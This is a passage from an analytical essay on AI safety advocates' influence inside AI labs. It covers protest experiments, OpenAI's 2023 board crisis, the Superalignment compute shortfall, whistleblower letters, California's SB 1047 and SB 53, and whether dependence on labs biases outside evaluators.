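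Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this with two online experiments on 2,772 people. Participants first read about one activist group. The researchers randomly varied whether its aims were moderate or radical, and whether its tactics were. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated it. Any difference in those ratings must come from what people had read about the first group.

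In the animal rights experiment, the first group wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all use of animals. It either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic and poured blood and entrails over streets and meat lorries. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years, or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its activists either marched peacefully, or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

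These are the average ratings of the moderate group. The two experiments used different scales, so only comparisons within an experiment make sense.

| Rating of the moderate group | Animal rights: first group peaceful | Animal rights: first group radical | Climate: first group peaceful | Climate: first group radical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How radical its tactics seemed | 2.28 | 2.15 | 19.1 | 14.9 |
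| Identification with it | 4.09 | 4.44 | 53.8 | 59.0 |
| Support for it | 5.01 | 5.25 | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to act for it | not measured | not measured | 48.9 | 53.1 |

In both experiments, radical tactics by one group slightly increased support for the moderate group, by about 0.14 standard deviations. At that effect size, a random person who had read about radical tactics would support the moderates more strongly than a random person who had read about peaceful ones about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The radicals themselves lost support. In the animal rights experiment, violent and disruptive tactics lowered support for them from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times as large as the moderates' gain.

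Other studies found mixed effects. Surveys of 1,415 people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's M25 motorway for a week in 2022 linked greater awareness of the protesters to more support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues showed invented newspaper articles about protests to 485 people in Britain and 455 in the United States. The radicals raised support for the moderates in the British experiment, and the American experiment found lower support for the radicals themselves. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three experiments in which blocking traffic, damaging property and similar acts reduced support for the cause itself.

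Only part of this applies to AI. Simpson and colleagues found that radical tactics increased support for the moderates, while a radical agenda had no significant effect on it. Yudkowsky's article is an extreme demand in a respectable magazine, so going by their results, it would have done little to increase support for the Future of Life Institute's milder letter. Blockades are closer to the radical tactics they tested. Hunger strikes fall somewhere in between, because the protester is the one who suffers.

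The participants also read about two groups with different names, one straight after the other, which Simpson and colleagues acknowledged may favour a contrast effect. In practice, opponents can deliberately lump moderates and radicals together. This is easy to do with "AI safety" because the term covers a research field, a set of jobs inside labs and, to many people, a protest movement. The radical tactics also did not change people's views on the wider issues, such as eating less meat or supporting climate policy, in either experiment. A moderate AI group might therefore become better liked without bringing a slowdown any closer.

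Most importantly for the trust claim, the participants in these experiments were members of the public reading about somebody else's conflict. A capabilities researcher at a lab is in the position of the fossil fuel employee whose car the activists threw stones at, and the experiments were not designed to study those employees. Such employees might be relieved to hear from a polite critic, or they might not want to hear from any critic.

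## What safety staff could and could not change inside labs, 2023 to 2025

Losing a lab's trust harms safety only if that trust was changing what the lab did. In 2022 Alexander more or less assumed that it was. Resignations, leaks and a lawsuit have since made it possible to check that assumption, at least for OpenAI, whose former leaders had to describe their quarrels under oath after Musk sued the company. Other labs may have had similar quarrels in private. The record also overrepresents failures, because a researcher who quietly gets a dangerous feature removed has no reason to resign or testify.

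In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, its members can leave (exit) or stay and object (voice). He thought loyalty made them slower to leave. In this section, loyalty means staying and going along with decisions. Hirschman also noticed that managers listen more carefully to people who might leave, but if those who care most leave first, few people remain to object.

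### The removal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI and could dismiss its chief executive. Its six members were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University who had worked for Open Philanthropy. A board seat for someone with Toner's concerns was the kind of influence Open Philanthropy had wanted from its 2017 grant.

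That October, Toner had co-written a paper on how companies and governments can signal their intentions about AI. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, the paper criticised the hype around ChatGPT and the "race to the bottom" on safety it may have set off, and praised Anthropic for initially holding back its chatbot, Claude. Futurism, citing a New York Times report, wrote that Altman met Toner about the paper and complained in an email that it put OpenAI at risk during a Federal Trade Commission investigation.

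The paper did not call for a slowdown, but Ilya Sutskever, a fellow safety advocate, still criticized Toner for it. In testimony published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he called the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI board member and said he had at one point supported removing her. Whether Toner breached a duty is debatable, because hers was to the non-profit's mission and not to the company's reputation, but insiders clearly face worse consequences for public criticism than outsiders do.

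The paper may have been a pretext for expelling Toner from the board. Willison (2023) quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who argued that expelling her would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have made permanent by appointing friendly directors. Five directors would have remained, so Altman and Brockman would have needed one more vote, presumably Sutskever's. But Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He testified that he had been waiting for a board majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened when several directors left for different reasons.

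The independent directors asked Sutskever for a memo, and he wrote 52 pages accusing Altman of lying and setting executives against each other. He sent it by disappearing email, and did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever later acknowledged that he had relied on second-hand knowledge, including about whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through a safety review.

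The board voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman and told the public only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Toner later testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving his honesty and resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). McCauley said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what he told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Murati complained that he said one thing to one person and the opposite to another (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman denied in testimony that he had tried to deceive the board (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

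Safety came into the dismissal mainly as an example of the honesty problem. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that Altman told the board a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Sutskever's memo also accused Altman of creating an environment not conducive to developing safe AI, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). But when OpenAI announced the results of a law firm's review in March 2024, it said the dismissal had not arisen from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The episode is therefore better described as an attempt by a board partly made up of safety-minded people to keep a chief executive accountable to it than as a failed attempt to slow AI.

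The board's attempt to remove Altman failed within five days. Microsoft offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI, and more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to go there unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Sutskever had "not expected them to feel strongly either way". He signed the letter too, and Leike, his co-leader on the Superalignment team, publicly called for the board to resign. At the trial, Sutskever called his reversal "a Hail Mary", made because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. Executives had warned that the company would not survive without Altman and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that letting it be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but did not think these were extreme enough.

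In Hirschman's terms, the staff threatened a mass exit, and Microsoft's offer made the threat credible. The directors had legal authority over a company that might have had almost no employees by the end of the week. But the more than 700 signatures don't prove that every signer rejected the board's worries. Some employees admired Altman, some distrusted directors who wouldn't explain themselves, and many expected to sell shares soon in a deal valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion. Refusing to sign also gets harder once most colleagues have signed. Nobody knows how the staff would have reacted if the board had published specific evidence of a danger.

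The loyalty of the engineers and researchers who made OpenAI's products mattered most, and the safety team couldn't have caused a mass departure. Friendship with capabilities researchers might have helped the board if the board had first persuaded some of them, but it kept the plan secret from nearly everyone whose support it would need.

### Anthropic, and a promise to stop competing

On the weekend after Altman's dismissal, the board discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. Sutskever didn't know which side had contacted the other first. He was very unhappy about the idea, but he recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", especially Toner. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call, but the talks ended almost at once because of practical obstacles Anthropic raised.

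The merger would have resembled something Dario Amodei had wanted while he was at OpenAI. According to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation, he pushed for a "merge and assist" clause in the company's charter, under which OpenAI would stop competing with another developer and help it if that developer came close to building AGI safely first. Keeping the clause was his top safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019, but as the deal closed he found that it gave Microsoft a veto over any such merger. The veto took away much of the clause's force. Amodei left OpenAI the following year.

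When OpenAI's lawyer questioned Sutskever in 2025, she went through the connections one at a time: Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, Open Philanthropy with Karnofsky, and Karnofsky had married Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. In 2017 Open Philanthropy had presented such ties as an advantage of its partnership with OpenAI. Now OpenAI's lawyer was using them to suggest a conflict of interest. (The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported. Musk's case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the board was right about Altman.)

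### The Superalignment team's missing computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team and publicly promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The team is a clearer test of the influence claim because this promise was specific. The team also had the lab's goodwill and a famous co-founder to lead it.

For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team, who all said it never got anything close to 20% of the company's computing power. OpenAI allocated computing power in quarterly budgets, and researchers could ask for extra between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, routinely turned down the team's requests for extra, and others including Murati were involved in the decisions. The team did publish research, including experiments in which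 a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage prevented its more ambitious projects. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later put the team's share at 1 to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on how the 20% was to be counted, which one of Kahn's sources said nobody had ever explained. The company could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. At 5% a year, the team should have received a little over 4% by the time it closed, about ten months after the announcement. If the New Yorker's figure is a share of the same total, OpenAI delivered less than half of that. Only a schedule that left most of the computing power until the end would excuse OpenAI, and it disbanded the team long before then.

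High demand for ChatGPT may have contributed to the shortage. In November 2023, demand was so high that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new paying subscribers, so many teams probably wanted more chips than they could get. Five of Kahn's sources said the problems grew worse after the fight over Altman. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for its share. But another source said the team had had these problems from the start.

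If the five are right, their account supports part of Alexander's warning. A safety leader moved against the head of the lab, and the safety team ended up with less. Revenge could explain this, but losing its best advocate could have hurt the team just as much. Either way, the team's influence seems to have depended heavily on Sutskever's standing, which makes it a fragile basis for a safety strategy. If the sixth source is right, even his standing wasn't enough.

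### Why people left in 2024

Sutskever and Leike resigned within about a day of each other in May 2024, and news reports treated the departures as one event, but the two men gave different explanations. Sutskever testified that he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better, and he soon founded Safe Superintelligence. His stated reason wasn't a protest, though he may have had others he preferred not to give.

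Leike first wrote only that he had resigned from OpenAI. Two days later he explained that he had disagreed with its leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", as quoted in Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for computing power, while safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He ended by asking OpenAI's remaining employees to "ship" the cultural change the company needed, according to Goldman (2024), so he still hoped that people inside could do what he couldn't.

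OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members of the team that it was reassigning them. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike, and said they wanted rigorous testing of models under development and a "harmony of safety and capabilities". Their statement could be a polite way to demote long-term safety research, or it could reflect a sincere view, shared by many safety researchers, that researchers learn more from testing real systems than from theorising about future ones.

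Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance, also left, saying he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. In August, Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported his estimate that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left. At the end of the year, OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. Rosie Campbell, a member of the team, testified that she could have taken another job at the company but saw no opening for the work she wanted to do, The Mendocino Voice reported.

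The departures fit Hirschman's worry well. Each resignation was understandable, and together they removed many of the people most likely to object to the next decision. But people who leave a lab can stay in the industry. Leike joined Anthropic the same month to continue similar research, so Anthropic gained some of the expertise OpenAI lost. If labs compete for safety researchers, threatening to leave gives those researchers some bargaining power, though apparently less than the whole staff of OpenAI had in November 2023.

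### The end of OpenAI's non-disparagement terms

Within days of Leike's resignation, safety researchers won a concession from OpenAI over its exit agreements. The company had required departing employees to agree not to criticise it or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Employees who broke the agreement could lose shares they had already earned, and OpenAI told them they would also lose those shares if they refused to sign. The people who spoke to Kahn about Superalignment did so anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their shares or both.

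Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After Vox published the terms, Altman wrote that he was "genuinely embarrassed", that he hadn't known about the provision and that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's shares. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take the shares, which makes it harder to believe that he didn't know. Before the end of May, OpenAI told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their vested shares and released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the obligation was mutual.

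Former staff asked OpenAI to drop the terms, and it did so in about a week. A safety employee's willingness to lose a fortune made the story much more powerful, but friendship with the leadership probably had little effect. OpenAI was already in trouble that week over a synthetic voice that resembled Scarlett Johansson's. The terms looked terrible to recruits and may have been hard to enforce in court. Dropping them cost the company almost nothing, whereas giving up a fifth of its computing power would have been very expensive.

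The concession made it easier to speak out in other ways. In April 2025 twelve former employees, most of whom had worked on safety or policy, asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit. One of them, Todor Markov, told Fortune (2025) that much of his life savings was in OpenAI shares and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won. The brief argued that the non-profit's control was essential to OpenAI's mission. In May OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control of the restructured company after all. OpenAI had been negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had the power to block the restructuring, so they are a likelier cause of the decision than the brief.

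### Who wrote the first safety frameworks?

The strongest evidence that safety staff influenced labs comes from safety frameworks, the policies that set out which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. ARC Evals, a testing group at Christiano's Alignment Research Center that later became METR, had developed much of the idea and advised companies on it. OpenAI followed in December with a framework from its Preparedness team, led by Aleksander Madry, a professor on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Anca Dragan, Helen King and Allan Dafoe, who worked on safety, responsibility and governance at Google DeepMind, introduced that company's framework in May 2024.

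Staff whose job was to make AI safer wrote policies that their employers adopted. Anthropic's policy, an early example, committed the company to stop training more powerful models if its models became dangerous faster than it could build the required safeguards. Anthropic rewrote that commitment in 2026. A lab would probably not invite people it regarded as enemies to draft such a document.

Outside pressure was rising at the same time. The Future of Life Institute demanded shared safety rules in March 2023, the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading companies in July, and the British government asked labs to publish their safety policies before its summit in November. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. A lab that expected regulation had good reason to write its own rules first. Most likely, governments made labs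 want a policy and friendly safety researchers supplied a good one. The researchers' drafts might have gone unused without the outside pressure, but labs might have published something much vaguer if they hadn't had those drafts. Christiano didn't think such policies could replace regulation.

A framework also has to change what a lab does, and Anthropic's did in May 2025. The company could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, so it released the model with tighter security and filters for dangerous biological and chemical requests. There is no sign that the framework caused a long delay.

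### Releases that labs delayed

Labs did sometimes wait, and said that safety was a reason. These are some of the best-known cases.

| Model | What the lab did | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Anthropic had a chatbot in 2022, before ChatGPT, but released it only in March 2023. | It was a young company with few products and much less computing power than its rivals. |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, citing months of safety work. | The same months made the model more useful and gave OpenAI and Microsoft time to build products on it. |
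| ChatGPT's advanced voice mode | OpenAI postponed the first release by a month in June 2024, partly so that the model would better detect and refuse certain content. | The company also wanted to improve the user experience and prepare its servers. |
| OpenAI's open-weight models | Altman postponed them in July 2025 for more safety tests, and they came out in August. | Strong free models from Chinese companies had just raised the standard that OpenAI had to meet. |

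Anthropic's delay of Claude is the clearest act of restraint, because the company gave up the chance to launch a chatbot first. But Anthropic's founders were safety advocates, so nobody had to persuade reluctant leaders. The delay therefore supports putting safety-minded people in charge of labs more than befriending those who already run them. The benefit was also brief, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

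The launch of GPT-4 came close to testing whether arguments for slowing down could change OpenAI's plans. The company hired expert forecasters to predict how the launch would affect the race between developers. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the acceleration, as would a quieter launch. OpenAI published these predictions alongside the model. It had done real safety work before the launch, but it did not wait the extra six months, whose only purpose would have been to slow the race.

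In all four cases the labs did not say publicly who asked for the extra time or whether anyone objected, so an outsider can't tell whether safety staff won the delay or executives wanted it anyway. Staff views are better documented in a less successful case. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date, and had invited staff to the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. The company's safety framework was five months old at the time of the launch. One insider said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners.

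### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, about two weeks after OpenAI began to retreat on its exit agreements, thirteen current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that labs know far more than the public about their systems' dangers and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Ordinary whistleblower laws were insufficient because these mostly protect people who report crimes, and many of the risks weren't yet illegal. They asked labs for four commitments:

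1. No agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no punishing critics by taking away money that they have already earned.
2. A verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. A culture in which current and former staff can raise such concerns publicly, so long as they protect trade secrets.
4. No retaliation against people who reveal confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

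The last demand is the boldest, because companies would have to tolerate what would normally be a breach of confidence. The letter says that employees should never release more confidential information than necessary, and that once a proper anonymous channel existed, they would have to use it first. This is close to a reasonable account of what an employee owes a lab.

Eleven of the thirteen signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. One of those two, Ramana Kumar, had signed the 2023 pause letter while he worked there and had since left. Five of the thirteen still worked at a lab, but only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name. The other four, all at OpenAI, stayed anonymous. They could have had private reasons, but their anonymity suggests that they didn't trust the company to take criticism well, despite what it had just promised.

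They may have been thinking of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team whom OpenAI had dismissed in April. He said that the company had earlier reprimanded him for sending the board a memo about weak security, and that it mentioned the memo when it dismissed him. OpenAI said that he had leaked information and that it had not dismissed him for raising concerns. Neither outsiders nor employees deciding whether to speak up can check which account is right.

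OpenAI told Fox Business that it agreed with the letter's call for government regulation. It had created a Safety and Security Committee the previous week, as VentureBeat noted, though many of the members were already on its board. In October Anthropic promised in its safety framework not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that would discourage employees from raising safety concerns publicly. The labs moved some way towards the first two demands, but they already faced a scandal over the exit agreements, so the letter was probably only part of the reason. No lab met the fourth demand, which would have given employees broad freedom to disclose secrets.

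### Lab employees and California's SB 1047

Some employees next asked the government for help, against their employers' wishes. SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow safety plans, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and protect whistleblowers. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or similarly severe harm, so supporting the bill was a mild kind of slowdown advocacy.

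OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. OpenAI argued that the bill would slow innovation and could drive companies out of California, and that the issue was better left to the federal government. Anthropic asked for substantial amendments, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher who had signed "Right to Warn", publicly criticised OpenAI's position. In September 2024, after the legislature passed the bill, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it.

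Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. Major companies, investors and several members of Congress from his own party had lobbied against it. In their letter, employees who built these systems could tell him that they disagreed with their companies, but they couldn't offer him much political support.

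The letter is still useful evidence on whether calling for caution betrays capabilities researchers, because some of the people supposedly betrayed had signed it. They spoke out without quitting and, unlike the signatories of the letter for Altman, publicly disagreed with their bosses. But the signatories, more than 100 people across five companies, including some who had already left, were a small minority, and the letter doesn't show what their colleagues thought.

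### What became law

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill, also by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, describe how they assessed new models for catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state. It left out the earlier bill's audits, shutdown requirement and ban on unreasonably dangerous releases. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the legislature's final vote.

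Lab employees could fairly claim some credit for SB 53. Wiener could turn their frameworks into law, and each large developer must now follow the framework it publishes. But a panel of experts appointed after the veto had also recommended transparency and whistleblower protection, and companies could accept SB 53 more easily because it mostly required what the leading labs already claimed to do. The law doesn't specify how strict a framework must be.

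SB 53's whistleblower rules meet only part of what the "Right to Warn" signatories wanted. They protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish these employees, or use a contract to silence them, if they reasonably believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk and report this to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a suitable person within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the person who reported a concern at least monthly, and brief their directors quarterly. The rules don't cover a capabilities researcher who comes across a danger outside their duties, or a safety researcher who goes to a newspaper, although other California laws may protect some of these people.

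## Whether closeness to labs biases safety researchers, the dispute since 2024

The lab employees who backed SB 1047 openly disagreed with their employers. Critics of the safety community think such people are rare, and that most safety researchers have learned to go easy on labs after years of working for them, testing their models and befriending their staff. Alexander wanted to protect the safety community's influence inside labs. If the critics are right, labs have also been influencing safety researchers, a problem known as capture.

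Capture is hard to prove because it looks like learning. When someone joins a lab and decides that its managers are sensible, salary and pleasant colleagues may have swayed them, but they may also know things that outsiders don't. The best evidence would be opinions that follow a person's interests more closely than the facts, as when a researcher excuses at one lab what they condemn at another.

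### Did the safety movement build the labs?

The harshest critique came from Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay for Palladium Magazine. He argued that people who feared superintelligence had spent two decades bringing it closer. They told rich and clever people that AI could become all-powerful, and some of those people went off to build it. His evidence includes these connections:

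- DeepMind's first investor, Peter Thiel, was a donor to Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events.
- Musk and Sutskever signed the 2015 open letter on AI safety and co-founded OpenAI months later.
- Anthropic received $500 million from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose chief executive was effective altruism's second-largest donor until his arrest for fraud.
- From 2015 to 2022, leaders of the movement supported a recruiting pipeline into the labs, whose heads came to speak and recruit at effective altruism conferences.

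Landau-Taylor says he foresaw this. In 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement whether their warnings might inspire people to speed AI up. He recalls that both thought it entirely plausible and that neither argued the benefits would outweigh the harm. He expects campaigners to repeat the mistake with governments. If they convince the United States that AI will decide humanity's future, he thinks, it will build AI for its military. He also thinks delay is useless, because American institutions are getting worse and would handle AGI less competently in ten years than today.

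Readers on LessWrong replied that he had misunderstood what the delay was for. They said most people who want to buy time want it for technical alignment research, whose results accumulate even while governments decline. One reader thought governments could speed up safety more than capabilities, because safety spending was only about $0.1 billion a year, against $200 billion for capabilities, so it had far more room to grow. Another said that most of the policy groups he criticised were working on transparency and safety research, not a pause. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* expected dangerous AI to cause smaller disasters first, and slower progress would then give people time to learn from them.

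Several readers nonetheless accepted his history, and one called the essay the best sociological account he had seen of the movement's last decade. But the history doesn't show what would have happened without the movement. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, while working on translation, and large technology companies had plenty of commercial reasons to pursue AI. Safety advocates probably affected which companies lead the field, and perhaps how soon it took off.

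A bad strategy doesn't prove bias either, since unbiased people can also make terrible mistakes. To show capture, Landau-Taylor would need evidence that money, careers or friendship kept safety researchers from noticing the mistake or admitting it. He comes closest with his claim that leading figures didn't begin to speak publicly against the labs until 2022.

### Salaries and company shares

If pay biases safety researchers, those with shares should criticise their lab less than similar people without any, and should become more critical once they have left or sold. OpenAI's old exit agreements fit this prediction, since they made former employees choose between their shares and their right to criticise. But people can keep quiet to protect their savings without changing their opinions, and it is much harder to show that shares change what people believe. Some people have argued against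 their own financial interests, as Todor Markov did in Musk's lawsuit. They are known because they spoke publicly, so their example is weak evidence about colleagues who stay silent.

Money can affect people who have never worked at a lab. Landau-Taylor points to the household of Holden Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei, which he says oversaw billions of dollars in charitable grants and separately controls Anthropic. "Controls" is an exaggeration, because Amodei is the company's president and one of seven founders. But the conflict of interest is real. A safety non-profit that hoped for a grant from Open Philanthropy had a reason to hesitate before attacking Anthropic, even if nobody at Open Philanthropy would have minded. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025.

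Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 makes this problem bigger, because many of its employees care about safety and may give away a lot of money. METR, the non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, says it already refuses funding from the companies whose models it evaluates and from their employees, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR*. It can do without that money because it raised $71 million from other donors in six months.

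### Access that a lab can withdraw

METR still needs the labs' models, and it accepts free use of them from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Most outside evaluators also depend on labs for access. To test a model thoroughly, they may need a version without its safeguards, details of how the lab trained it, or a look at its internal workings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that developers still decide whether to grant this access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) found that evaluators typically get too little access, and limited technical information and time.

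Researchers who test models without an invitation are in a weaker position. They risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recounts that more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for legal protection for such testing in March 2024.

If this dependence biases evaluators, we would expect them to soften their reports or avoid awkward questions, and labs to drop those who don't. The terms that labs have sought would make this easier. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies and publish without editorial control. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said both labs were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as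 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but did not seek approval over whole reports. Reuters also saw a contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent.

Ten days later Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access close to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of material such as customer data and certain details of a model's design. METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

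These are good terms, but only METR has them. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic plans three levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level can publish without Anthropic's permission, while those at the lowest, including the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, need its consent. Anthropic also told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides establish a working relationship. An evaluator who hopes for better terms therefore has a reason to be agreeable at first.

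Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. It pays Accenture for the work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

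An evaluator's bias changes how strong its reports are as evidence. In an invented example, one new model in five is dangerous. An independent evaluator flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, while an evaluator afraid of losing access flags only 40% of dangerous models and 2% of safe ones. The table shows how likely a model is to be dangerous after each kind of report.

| | Independent evaluator | Fearful evaluator |
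|---|---|---|
| After a reassuring report | 5% | 13% |
| After an alarm | 67% | 83% |

Readers should therefore trust a fearful evaluator's reassurance less and its criticism more. But they rarely know how fearful an evaluator is.

The evidence for this pressure is much stronger than the evidence that evaluators give in to it. METR published an unflattering report on OpenAI's agents in August 2026 and got wider access at Anthropic in October. But Anthropic is OpenAI's rival, so the wider access is weak evidence of how a lab treats an evaluator that has just embarrassed it.

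Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that independent evaluation depends on the goodwill of a few companies, which leaves it open to capture. They want to separate the people who pay for an evaluation from the people who carry it out. They work for evaluation organisations, so they have an interest in the answer, but their diagnosis matches the contracts. Legal requirements would reduce the dependence. Illinois will require annual outside audits of large developers from 2028, but California's new system for approving evaluators doesn't oblige any lab to use one.

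### Careers that lead into labs

If the hope of a lab job biases safety researchers, we would expect those who want one to criticise labs less, and organisations that give career advice to play down the drawbacks of lab work. Staff move freely between labs and their evaluators. METR's team includes former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its founder, Beth Barnes, left OpenAI in 2022, partly because she thought a neutral organisation should develop AI safety tests. She described herself in TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* as one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees, and expected to be more comfortable and more effective outside the company.

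Barnes's departure fits Hirschman's worry that the people most willing to object leave first. A lab's staff could then sound less critical even though nobody had changed their mind.

Others have moved from evaluators to labs. Mikita Balesni worked at Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, and Tomek Korbak at Britain's AI Security Institute, before they joined OpenAI. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed them and a third employee, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Balesni and Korbak believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. If they are right, joining OpenAI had not made them as loyal as it wanted.

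The non-profit 80,000 Hours, which advises people who want to do good with their careers, has long encouraged safety-minded people to work at labs. Its early guides to AI safety named DeepMind and OpenAI among the places to work. In 2022 it published anonymous answers from people in the field, who disagreed about whether someone worried about AI should take a job that advances capabilities. In 2023 it said that working at a lab might be the best option for some readers and harmful for others.

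After the scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements, a LessWrong post in July 2024 urged 80,000 Hours to remove the company from its job board. The organization kept listing OpenAI jobs in safety and security because it thought they could still do good. Its revised guide, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, advises readers to judge each job separately and is much more favorable to safety and security work than to advancing capabilities. The advice has become more cautious over time, the opposite of what we would expect if labs had captured 80,000 Hours. But labs still gain staff from it, and 80,000 Hours has received much of its funding from Open Philanthropy.

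### Confidentiality

Confidentiality can mislead the public even when it doesn't bias any researcher. A sign of this would be outsiders learning important facts late, from leaks, court cases and former employees. That has happened repeatedly at OpenAI, where the Superalignment team's shortage of computing power became public only after the team had closed.

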